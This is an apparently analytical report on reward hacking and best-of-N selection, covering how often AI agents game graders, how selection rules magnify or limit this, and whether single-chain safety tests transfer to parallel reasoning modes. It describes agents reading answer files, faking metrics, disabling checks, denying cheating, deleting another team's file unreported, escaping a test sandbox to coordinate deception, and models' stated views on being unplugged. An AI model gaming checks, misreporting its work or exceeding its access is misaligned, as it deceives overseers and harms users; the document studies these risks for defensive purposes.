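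A public case of this occurred in February 2025, after the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster versions of the small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside users tested the programs and found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let programs avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

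In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the mathematicians Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied Google DeepMind's program-search system AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They often saw the same problem, which they call a cheating phenomenon. One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold over a whole range. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator checks 1,000 points, the search can find a function that dips below zero between them. Another cause was the use of cheap language models as judges, because the search found outputs that fooled them. Neither flaw would matter much for one honest attempt, since few people would accidentally write a function that is negative only between the checked points.

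Agents with access to files and a command line have more ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes two. In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its directory, found a grader file containing the answers, and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train and evaluate a predictive model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions and saw that it checked only that a report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The agent made up the numbers and submitted an empty model file.

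The o3 submission was correct, and a stricter test of the output would have accepted it too. This matters for search because the selector usually receives only the result. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) reports two accepted runs of one data-matching task that earned the same reward. One built a working method from the supplied files, and the other downloaded the hidden answers from the internet.

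Moving the checker out of the agent's reach doesn't always help either. In a theorem-proving task from the same collection, the checker ran in isolation and rebuilt the project from scratch. But the submitted files included a setting that turned off the proof system's central check, so an invalid proof received full marks.

### When one gamed run is enough to win

The damage a gamed run does depends on whether the evaluator gives a pass-or-fail result or a numeric score. A pass-or-fail test scores gamed runs the same as honest passes, so a system that picks a passing run at random picks a gamed one at the rate they occur among passing runs. That rate follows the same formula as for false positives, with cheating in place of luck. If an agent solves a task honestly in 50% of runs and games it in 0.8%, only 1.6% of the passing runs are gamed. If the honest solve rate is 0.1% and the gaming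 rate is unchanged, 89% are gamed.

A numerical score such as speed works differently because a program that skips the computation can appear a hundred times faster than any one that performs it. A single gamed run in the pool then decides the result, so the selected unsafe rate equals exposure.

Evaluators face this problem when they report a best-of-k score, the highest score an agent reaches in k runs. METR, a research group that tests what AI agents can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks but in 30.4% on a set of research-engineering tasks. On the second set, the model could see the entire scoring program. In one case, its supposedly faster program retrieved the answer the scoring system had already computed.

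If those rates were the same for every task in each set, at least one of eight runs would be gamed about 5% of the time on the software tasks and 94% of the time on the research tasks. Averaging the scores would dilute a false one, but taking the maximum keeps it in full. A best-of-k score is therefore meaningful only if someone finds the gamed runs and gives them no credit before taking the maximum.

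Detecting this kind of cheating automatically is hard. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, reports on a Meta test that uses 169 recorded runs of research agents. In 41 runs the agent cheated on its own, and in the other 128 the researchers inserted the cheating. A run had 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 at locating the cheating commands, with both misses and false alarms lowering the score. Every model outside the top two scored below 53. Locating the exact command is harder than deciding whether a run contains any cheating, so a filter that only has to make that yes-or-no decision might do better than these scores suggest.

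Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

### How often current agents cheat

The latest base rates for reward hacking come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a much higher rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

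Some behaviour counted as cheating is harmful in itself. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Suppose a system ran GPT-6.2 Astra 64 times on one task, and a gamed run always got the highest score. If every task had the same rate of 0.8%, the system would return a gamed run with probability

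1 − 0.992^64

or about 40%. So a model that almost never cheats in a single run could still produce a gamed result in two out of five searches.

But tasks differ, and 40% is the highest figure that an average of 0.8% allows. The same average could come from a few scenarios in which cheating is tempting and many in which it never occurs:

| How the 0.8% might arise across 25 scenarios | Gamed result, 1 run | Gamed result, 64 runs |
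|---|---|---|
| 0.8% in every scenario | 0.8% | 40% |
| 4% in five scenarios, 0% in the rest | 0.8% | 19% |
| 20% in one scenario, 0% in the rest | 0.8% | 4% |

In the last row, 64 runs are almost certain to include a gamed one in the bad scenario and include none in the other 24 scenarios, so more runs would add almost no risk. A developer could find out which row is closest to its own case by looking at the results for each scenario separately.

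How often real agents cheat seems to vary greatly with the kind of task. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in 21 text-based games, so that a program could record every time an agent used one. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file containing the solution, but it exploited a planted bug in the game's code in 28% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file in 7.2% of its runs and exploited the bug in 8%. It also read its opponent's secret instructions in about a third of the two-player runs. Each run consisted of three games, so the rates per game are lower.

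Search also magnifies the uncertainty about the average rate. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. If the rate is the same everywhere, the chance of at least one occurrence in 64 runs is between 54% and 99% over that interval.

Other tests have found very different rates of cheating. Thaman found rates between 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero among 13 older models. Each model was given 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that never cheated in the test could still have a true rate of up to about 4%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training with R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning, cheated only 0.6% of the time. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating, but doesn't quite prove it, because the two models also differ in other ways.

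Cheating is also common in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to look for unintended ways in. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking challenges, each of which required finding a secret string. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts solved the challenge legitimately. In the other passes, agents looked up published solutions or read the string from the testing infrastructure. The check never accepts a wrong string, but as a test of hacking skill it has a false-positive rate of about 21%, the share of attempts without a legitimate solution that still passed.

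Instructions reduce cheating, but not enough for a large search. When Kouremetis added a prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though it rose for four models. Thaman got a larger relative reduction by changing the environment, for example by removing the grader's files from the agent's reach. This cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Over 64 independent runs at those rates, the chance of at least one exploit would fall from 99% to 40%.

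### Hard tasks are worse on both counts

In agents, α and ε seem to move together, although the false-positive formula treats them as separate quantities. Roth and colleagues made three puzzles harder in five steps, for instance by allowing fewer guesses in the word game Wordle, and found that cheating increased with difficulty for most models and puzzles. Thaman found that models that almost never exploited the standard tasks exploited harder versions more often. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, adds that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck.

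Suppose an agent solves an easy task in half of its runs and games the tests in 1% of the others. About 1% of its passes are then gamed. Now suppose it solves a harder task in only 5% of its runs. If it still games the tests in 1% of the others, 16% of its passes are gamed. If it games them in 5% of the others, the share is 49%. Developers are most likely to pay for a large search on hard tasks, because a single attempt rarely solves them.

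The extreme case is a task with no honest solution. Thaman describes *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a set of coding tasks whose tests no legitimate program can pass. The honest solve rate is zero, so every pass comes from cheating and the formula gives a false share of 100%. More submissions can raise the pass rate only by adding false passes. An agent with a 10% chance of gaming the tests on each independent submission would pass 65% of such tasks within ten submissions.

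### Starting again is different from carrying on

Everything so far assumes independent attempts, as in best-of-N sampling. Many agents instead retry within one run, so the context for each new attempt contains a record of the earlier ones, including error messages, failed ideas and any exploit that worked.

Roth and colleagues measured how much this record matters. They had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, 20 times each, with the earlier games kept in context and a file containing the solution hidden among other files. The models often started cheating only after they had won and lost several games. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always opened it again in later games. Two other models never cheated in this setting.

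The effect of such persistence depends on what the system returns. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of discovering an exploit, and compare ten attempts made separately with ten made in one run, in which the agent reuses any exploit it has found:

| | Ten independent attempts | Ten attempts in one run |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is gamed | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| The last attempt is gamed | 1% | 9.6% |
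| Average number of gamed attempts | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Exposure is the same in both columns. If the system returns the attempt with the highest score and gamed attempts always score highest, the single run is no worse for the user than independent attempts. If the system returns the last attempt, as most agents do, the risk is almost ten times as high with the single run. The single run also leaves fewer honest attempts to fall back on. If one of ten independent attempts is gamed, a better check could still choose one of the other nine, but a run that finds the exploit on its second attempt leaves only the first.

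The table leaves out how the length of an attempt may affect the chance of an exploit. Zheng and colleagues examined 456 recorded runs and found that exploits usually appeared partway through, after the agent had done some legitimate work. A fresh attempt that ends early may never reach that point. In a long attempt, the agent has time to fail, explore its surroundings and come across the grader's files, so its chance of discovering an exploit probably rises as the attempt goes on.

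### Exploits that spread between agents

Separate runs are no longer independent when agents can see each other's work. In Harvard-affiliated research that Newsroom America reported in November 2026, 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work.

A large pool of agents can protect less against cheating when the agents copy each other. If 64 agents work separately and each has a 0.8% chance of cheating, a pool with one gamed run will usually have about 63 honest ones. If they share their results and most of them copy the first exploit that passes, few honest runs may remain, and a majority vote would return the exploit. Program search has this weakness by design, since it shows the model the highest-scoring earlier programs and asks for a better one. Removing exploits from the set of earlier programs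 would stop the search from building on them, but only if the developer catches them.

Agents may also set up the sharing themselves. According to Faisal, in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped from their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Because the agents were communicating, a formula that assumes independent runs would have been wrong for calculating the experiment's risk.

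## Which selection rules limit the harm from a flawed scorer?

A developer who can't fix a flawed scorer can still have the system draw fewer candidates, pick at random among the high-scoring ones, or lower the scores that are most uncertain. Each of these rules can stop true reward from collapsing as N grows. But most of the tests measured quality or accuracy rather than unsafe outputs, and each rule has a setting that is hard to choose well without some correctly labelled answers.

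### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N to an auction. If every bidder misjudges an item's value a little, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse. If 100 candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, the selected candidate's score will be about 0.5 too high on average, compared with about 0.2 in a pool of four.

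The curse costs the user nothing here, but it does harm when the most overrated answers are also worse than the others.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses direction exactly once. This leaves the same four curve shapes that Yano and colleagues found. The theorem requires true reward to be bounded and selection to be greedy, which means that stronger selection always makes a higher-scoring answer more likely relative to a lower-scoring one. Best-of-N is greedy in this sense, with selection getting stronger as N increases.

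The published theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose that true reward is 0 for the lowest-scoring answers, 0.5 at the 50th percentile of scores, 0.1 at the 90th and 0.4 at the very top, and changes linearly between those points. Best-of-N then gives an average true reward of 0.27 at N = 1, 0.29 at N = 2, 0.24 at N = 8 and 0.37 at N = 100, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-N, the curve does turn at most once if true reward itself turns at most once as the score rises. If true reward rises up to some rank and then falls, each extra candidate moves weight from the rising part to the falling part, so the average can switch from improving to declining only once.

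### HedgeTune

If the curve has a single peak, finding the best N is a search along one line. Khalaf and colleagues call their version HedgeTune:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both a proxy score and a true reward, for instance from a more expensive judge.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, from 0 to 1.
3. Find the N at which ∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0, where r(u) is the true reward at rank u.
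4. Round N to the nearest whole number.

The integral has the same sign as the change in average true reward when N increases slightly. At N = 10, the factor 1 + N ln u is negative below the 90th percentile and positive above it, because drawing more candidates shifts probability from lower ranks to higher ones. The gains and losses cancel where average true reward peaks.

In one of the paper's examples, true reward is highest at about the 92nd percentile of proxy scores and falls to zero at the very top. The formula for that example gives:

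| N | 1 | 4 | 12 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

HedgeTune finds the peak, which is at 12 or 13 candidates.

A developer can use the labelled sample to estimate average true reward at every N from 1 to 1,000, without relying on the theorem or generating new text. The full curve would show any second turn. This check is useful because a service usually sets one N for all prompts, and the average over many prompts can have several peaks even if each prompt has only one.

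### Picking at random among good scores

HedgeTune can also tune rules other than best-of-N. Soft Best-of-N, which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier, draws N candidates and then picks one at random, with probability

exp(λ sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λ sⱼ)

where sᵢ is the score of candidate i. With λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely. As λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the chances are 9%, 24% and 67% at λ = 1, and the top answer gets more than 99% at λ = 5.

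A selection rule is safer if it limits how much it can favour any one answer. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it was under the base policy. If the scores are ranks between 0 and 1, Soft Best-of-N with λ = 5 makes the highest-scoring answer about five times as likely, no matter how many answers are sampled.

Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of candidates instead:

1. Draw a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and add one.
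2. Generate that many candidates.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

With μ = 3, the system draws four candidates on average, and about 5% of the time it draws only one. The developer can vary μ continuously, whereas N has to jump from 1 to 2. This method also comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high proxy score and a small KL divergence from the base policy, within 0.007 nats if the scores are evenly distributed. Sampling from the ideal distribution would require summing over every possible continuation of the text.

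Best-of-Poisson is nearly optimal for the proxy reward, but it does not by itself address the scorer's errors. With an average of 20 candidates, it can make an answer up to 20 times as likely, just as best-of-20 can.

### What the experiments found

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues built a deliberately flawed proxy scorer. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and treated one reward model's scores as the true reward. The proxy matched these scores except that it ranked the best summaries in reverse. True reward rose and then fell under both best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, Soft Best-of-N with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

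The proxies in the second experiment were flawed because of how they were trained. They had only 44 million parameters and learned from 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed. A larger reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward for 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as N grew, a pattern that was more noticeable with noisy labels or little training data. In these runs, Soft Best-of-N with a well-chosen λ reached about the same peak and stayed close to it at larger N. In other runs, selecting by the proxy made answers worse from the start, and the best setting was not to select at all. In a few, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and improved only when N was large.

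In a conference presentation of the work, Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning also reduced reward hacking on multiple-choice exam questions and graduate-level science questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Soft Best-of-N is harder to tune than the other two rules because the single-peak theorem isn't known to cover it and the basic numerical method was unstable. Trying a range of values for λ is a reasonable alternative.

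### Pessimism and coverage

Pessimism means assuming the worst where the scorer's knowledge is thin. Strong selection favours unusual answers, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* works out how much this can cost. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on answers from the base policy. On the answers that the system returns, the average error can be as large as

ε √C

where C is the average, over returned answers, of how many times more likely selection has made them. For best-of-N, C is about N/2 in large pools. With ε = 0.05, the possible error is 0.08 at N = 4, 0.35 at N = 100 and 1.1 at N = 1,000. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the last figure is no limit at all.

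The pessimistic rule in that paper keeps C low by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Constrained pessimistic sampling applies the same idea after a safety filter. The rule is guaranteed to fall short of any better policy's average true reward by at most about ε√C, with C now calculated for the better policy. This shortfall doesn't grow with N if the developer sets the limit well.

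The guarantee is useful only if C is modest (the coverage condition). If the better policy always gives a careful answer and the base policy does so 10% of the time, C is 10, and with ε = 0.05 the shortfall is at most about 0.16. If the base policy gives a careful answer only once in 1,000 tries, C is 1,000 and the guarantee gives no useful limit on the shortfall. Pessimism can stop a scorer from ruining a decent model's answers, but it can't compensate for a model that rarely writes good ones.

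### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* objects that this kind of pessimism restrains all unusual answers alike, including the good ones. Its own method, called caution, estimates how unfamiliar each individual answer is.

It adapts an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program gets a reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Here bad prediction leads to a penalty. The researchers took the internal activations that the reward model produces partway through reading an answer, and trained a second, smaller network to predict them. The training data were the base model's own answers to ordinary prompts, so nobody had to judge whether those answers were right. On a familiar kind of answer the prediction is close, and on a strange one it is far off. The system returns the candidate with the highest value of

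score − w × (prediction error)

where w sets the strength of the penalty and the prediction error is a squared distance. Suppose a normal solution has a score of 1.5 and an error of 0.2, and a page of repeated phrases has a score of 2.5 and an error of 2.0. With w = 1 the totals are 1.3 and 0.5, and the normal solution wins.

The researchers tested this with Llama-3.2-3B and a public reward model on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths problems (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). They trained the predictor on GSM8K only. The table shows the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

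| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline in accuracy. A version that predicted the output of a random network, as the original curiosity method does, was much less effective. At the best penalty strength, accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% with caution and 74.9% with the random-network version.

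Most surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that the system did best on the two harder sets when it ignored the reward model and returned the most familiar-looking answer. The reward model must have been a very poor guide on those sets, so the experiment shows that caution helps with a bad scorer but provides little evidence about its effect with a good one.

It also shows that the right strength depends on the task. On GSM8K, the best setting kept some weight on the reward model, but on the other datasets the best of the three selectors gave it none. Choosing w requires labelled answers, although the predictor itself does not.

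A familiar answer can still be unsafe. The 60 ml answer to the parent's question about paracetamol looks like any other worked dose calculation, so it would probably get little penalty. If a model complies with most versions of a harmful request, complying may look more familiar than refusing.

### Does plain best-of-N deserve its bad reputation?

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-N depends on how one measures success. The earlier analysis used average true reward. Developers more often measure the win rate, which is how often people or a judge prefer the system's answer to another one, with ties counting as half. Reward models also learn from comparisons, so it is unclear what the exact size of a "true reward" would mean. Adam Block also co-wrote both papers on pessimism, so the reply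 partly corrects his own earlier work.

Their measure of the scorer's error, ε, is the chance that it misjudges which of two random answers is better. They prove that best-of-N's win rate falls short of a better policy's by at most roughly

N ε log(1/ε) + (a term for missing good answers)

The first term is the loss from reward hacking and grows with N. The second shrinks as N grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the better policy's. With N chosen optimally, best-of-N does as well in the worst case as any rule that uses the same samples and scores, up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier pessimistic rule can do far worse on win rate. Sriraman and Block add that well-tuned best-of-N mostly beat the pessimistic rule in earlier experiments, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples.

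So plain best-of-N works well when judged by win rate, provided N is chosen well. It also works well on average true reward when answers are either right or wrong, because the two measures are then equivalent. The worst case can still be bad. If a scorer misjudges 3% of random pairs, the first term of the limit passes 1 at about N = 10, and the limit then no longer rules out any win rate.

Win rate is an inadequate measure of safety because it doesn't capture how bad the losses are. Suppose two systems each beat the base model's answer 99% of the time. The first system's losing answers are a little clumsy, while the second's contain a dangerous dose, such as 60 ml, for a parent to give. If a win scores +0.1, a clumsy answer −0.1 and a dangerous dose −100, the first system averages about +0.1 and the second about −0.9.

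This difference also explains why the two mathematical results disagree. The proof against best-of-N uses rare answers whose true reward differs greatly from their score. Sriraman and Block explain that best-of-N is optimal in their analysis because such answers hardly affect win rate. A developer who worries about rare and serious harm has good reason to prefer the earlier measure.

### Choosing from the top few percent

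Sriraman and Block accept that best-of-N fails when N is too large, and they propose a simpler remedy than the earlier ones. The system draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score and returns one of them at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks from the top 50. No answer can become more than about M times as likely as it was without selection, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

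Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is unsafe and that the scorer always ranks unsafe answers first:

| Selected unsafe rate | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.2% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Random pick from the top 5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The first column shows that a developer can get the same protection by drawing only 20 candidates. The extra candidates in a larger pool help a little. A random pick from the top 5% of a large pool has an average rank of 97.5% and, in this example, is unsafe 0.2% of the time. Best-of-39 has the same average rank but is unsafe 0.4% of the time. Whether halving a small risk justifies several times the computation depends on the product. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to stay dominant wherever a developer doesn't need performance to hold up as N grows.

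### Labels, computation and good scorers

| Rule | Labelled answers needed | Extra computation | If the scorer is good | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N or Best-of-Poisson, tuned with HedgeTune | To find the peak | Almost none | Tuning allows a large pool | Reward-model scores, accuracy |
| Soft Best-of-N | To set λ | Almost none | Tuning allows a high λ | Reward-model scores, accuracy |
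| Pessimistic sampling | To set the limit | Some, to find the cut-off | A tight limit wastes good scores | Harmful requests, in the version with a safety filter |
| Caution | Only to set w | A small network to train and two more passes per answer | May reject good but unusual answers | Accuracy |
| Random pick from the top N/M | To set M | Almost none | Gives up a little quality | Theory only |

The early-stopping rule from Yano and colleagues needs no labels, but it has to estimate from the scores which group of answers is good.

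Combining several scorers is another option. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes a combination of language models and reward models, each weighted by its reliability. After the researchers tuned the weights on a small set of labelled answers, results kept improving with more samples and beat best-of-N. Combining models helps less when their errors overlap, and overlapping errors also limited voting among several models in the radiology experiment.

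Limiting selection loses some of the benefit of a good scorer, as Wachi and colleagues found with the Skywork reward model. HedgeTune could avoid this loss, because labels would show that stronger selection was helping.

### Tuning for safety instead of quality

The best setting depends on what the labels measure, so the developer has to decide how bad an unsafe answer is before any of these rules can find it. Suppose that true reward runs from 0 to 1 and an unsafe answer counts as 0. If a larger N raises the unsafe rate from 0.1% to 1%, average true reward falls by less than 0.01. A gain of 0.02 in ordinary quality would outweigh this, and HedgeTune would choose the larger N. If an unsafe answer counts as −10 instead, the same increase lowers average true reward by at least 0.09, and the smaller N is better.

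The labelled answers also have to come from the top of the ranking, because more than 99% of the answers that best-of-100 returns are in the top 5% by score. If a developer labels 1,000 answers at random, only about 50 will be in that range, and if 1% of answers there are unsafe, those 50 will probably include one unsafe answer or none. Scoring an answer takes much less effort than having a person judge it, so it makes more sense to score 20,000 answers and label the top 1,000.

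*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports results on safety benchmarks. Its method improved safety, helpfulness and reasoning, and was more robust to reward hacking.

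## Do safety results from one reasoning chain carry over to parallel modes?

Some AI companies sell a slower and more expensive setting in which a model follows several chains of reasoning at once and then gives one answer. OpenAI calls this setting Pro, and Google calls it Deep Think. Most published safety tests use the ordinary setting, which follows a single chain. Their results are a reasonable guide to the parallel setting if it runs the same model and its method of choosing the final answer favours neither safe nor unsafe answers. Users can't check the second condition, and the companies have published little that would settle it.

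### Longer chains and larger pools

A model can use more computation on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or by writing several chains whose answers a system then compares or combines. On the parent's question about paracetamol, a longer chain gives the model time to reread the label and correct a misreading. Eight separate chains don't correct one another, so a chain that misreads the label still gives 60 ml as its answer, and the parent avoids that dose only if the system picks a different one.

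A longer chain changes p, the unsafe rate per sample. Running more chains in parallel does not change p, but it changes which candidate the selector gives the user, which can raise or lower the unsafe rate among selected outputs. A single-chain test measures p at one chain length and does not measure the selector's effect.

### Longer chains help most when the rule is clear

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on inputs designed to make them break a rule or give a wrong answer. The researchers only asked the models to reason for longer and didn't train them against these inputs. On many tasks, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

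The clearest gains came on tasks where failure was unambiguous, such as arithmetic. On requests for harmful information, attacks often kept succeeding however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since even human graders often disagreed about whether a reply gave general information or usable help. They compare the model to a judge, who can't make a vague law clearer by spending more time on a case. On some tasks, attacks initially succeeded more often as reasoning increased, apparently because the model needed a minimum amount of reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions.

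Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the exercise with 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a limit between 100 and 16,000 tokens of reasoning. A model that reached the limit had to answer at once, and one that finished early got the word "Wait" and carried on. Judged by final answers alone, longer reasoning helped or made little difference:

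| Test of the final answer | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores instructions planted in a document | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Keeps a secret from the user | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Refuses harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

In the first two tests, the prompt specified what the model should protect or ignore, and extra reasoning gave the model more chance to apply that instruction. In the third, the model relied on its training to judge what was harmful.

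### Statements about being switched off

Longer reasoning can also change what a model says about itself. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, such as whether they were okay with being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the accepting answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with the most. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at about 71%.

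This is weak evidence of danger. The models chose between written options and took no action, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. Longer reasoning had no clear effect on most of the study's other safety questions. But a parallel mode could magnify a shift of this size. If every question had the same rate, a majority of 21 answers would accept being unplugged 83% of the time at the first rate and 39% at the second, so a 13-point gap would grow to 44 points.

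Gema and colleagues studied only single chains, but in one experiment they sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by reasoning length. Those five answers form a pool of candidates like the one a parallel method would choose from. The questions asked for a trivial count, such as how many fruits someone had, and included irrelevant statements about probability. With five such statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70% for the shortest chains to about 30% for the longest. A scorer that rewarded thorough-looking reasoning would often pick wrong answers from these pools, so a developer can't assume that the candidate with the most reasoning is the safest.

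### Models mostly decide before they reason

Extra reasoning may do so little for harmful requests because whether a model refuses is largely settled before it writes any visible reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found this pattern in four open models. The researchers trained a simple predictor on each model's internal activations at the first reasoning token. Given one prompt that ended in a refusal and one that ended in compliance, the predictor ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The word at that position was far less predictive, so the information was in the activations.

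They also cut chains short after the first fifth and sampled eight final responses from each cut. To measure disagreement they used

4q (1 − q)

where q is the share of refusals. The value is 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight agree. The average was below 0.2 for every model, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. Passages in which a model seemed to weigh refusing against complying usually came after the outcome was already fixed.

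With reasoning turned on, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. No model improved on both kinds of prompt. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply with more requests, including harmful ones, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

This suggests that the timing of branching matters in parallel modes. If a search splits a chain after its first fifth, the branches will mostly refuse together or comply together, leaving the selector little to choose from. Chains that start from scratch can differ more, but they share a prompt, which already predicts most outcomes. The selector would then matter mainly on borderline prompts, such as those that drew both refusals and full answers in *The Instability of Safety*.

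### When the intermediate steps count as output

Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they judged the reasoning as well as the answer. If a model copies a secret into its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, anyone who reads the reasoning still learns the secret. When the researchers looked at the reasoning, the rate at which R1-Qwen-14B ignored planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On harmful requests, the decline was 20% to 40%.

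Wu and colleagues explain the decline with the formula for exposure, using tokens in place of candidates. If every token has at least a one-in-10,000 risk of producing a violation, the chance that a chain contains one is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Much of the decline therefore results from the measure itself, because a longer chain has more chances for a violation and later text can't remove it. They add that the practical harm depends on what an attacker wants, and that a violation in the reasoning may not help someone who needs to control the final answer.

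Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model uses tools while it reasons, because a tool call can have effects before the answer exists. The risk is greater in a parallel mode. If each of eight chains independently has a 1% chance of sending an email it shouldn't, the chance that at least one does is 7.7%, and discarding that chain doesn't unsend the email. A developer can avoid this by giving each chain its own copy of the environment, or by letting only the selected chain act.

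OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that monitoring systems generally infer a model's behaviour better from longer reasoning. If a parallel mode splits the same budget among several shorter chains, each chain might be less informative to a monitor, though the monitor would have more chains to compare.

### What OpenAI tested in its Pro settings

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it did not rerun its safety evaluations in the parallel setting. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that GPT-5 Pro was the same model using parallel computation, so the company considered the single-chain results "strong proxies".

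For GPT-5.5, in April 2026, OpenAI kept that default but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Most of the published figures concern biology:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Reference level |
|---|---|---|---|
| General biochemistry | 32.3% | 39.3% | A rise of 30 points over the previous model's 31.0% |
| Telling binding proteins from close non-binding ones | 0.4% | 0.0% | 50% |
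| Designing DNA that binds to given proteins | 13.8% | 16.5% | 80% |
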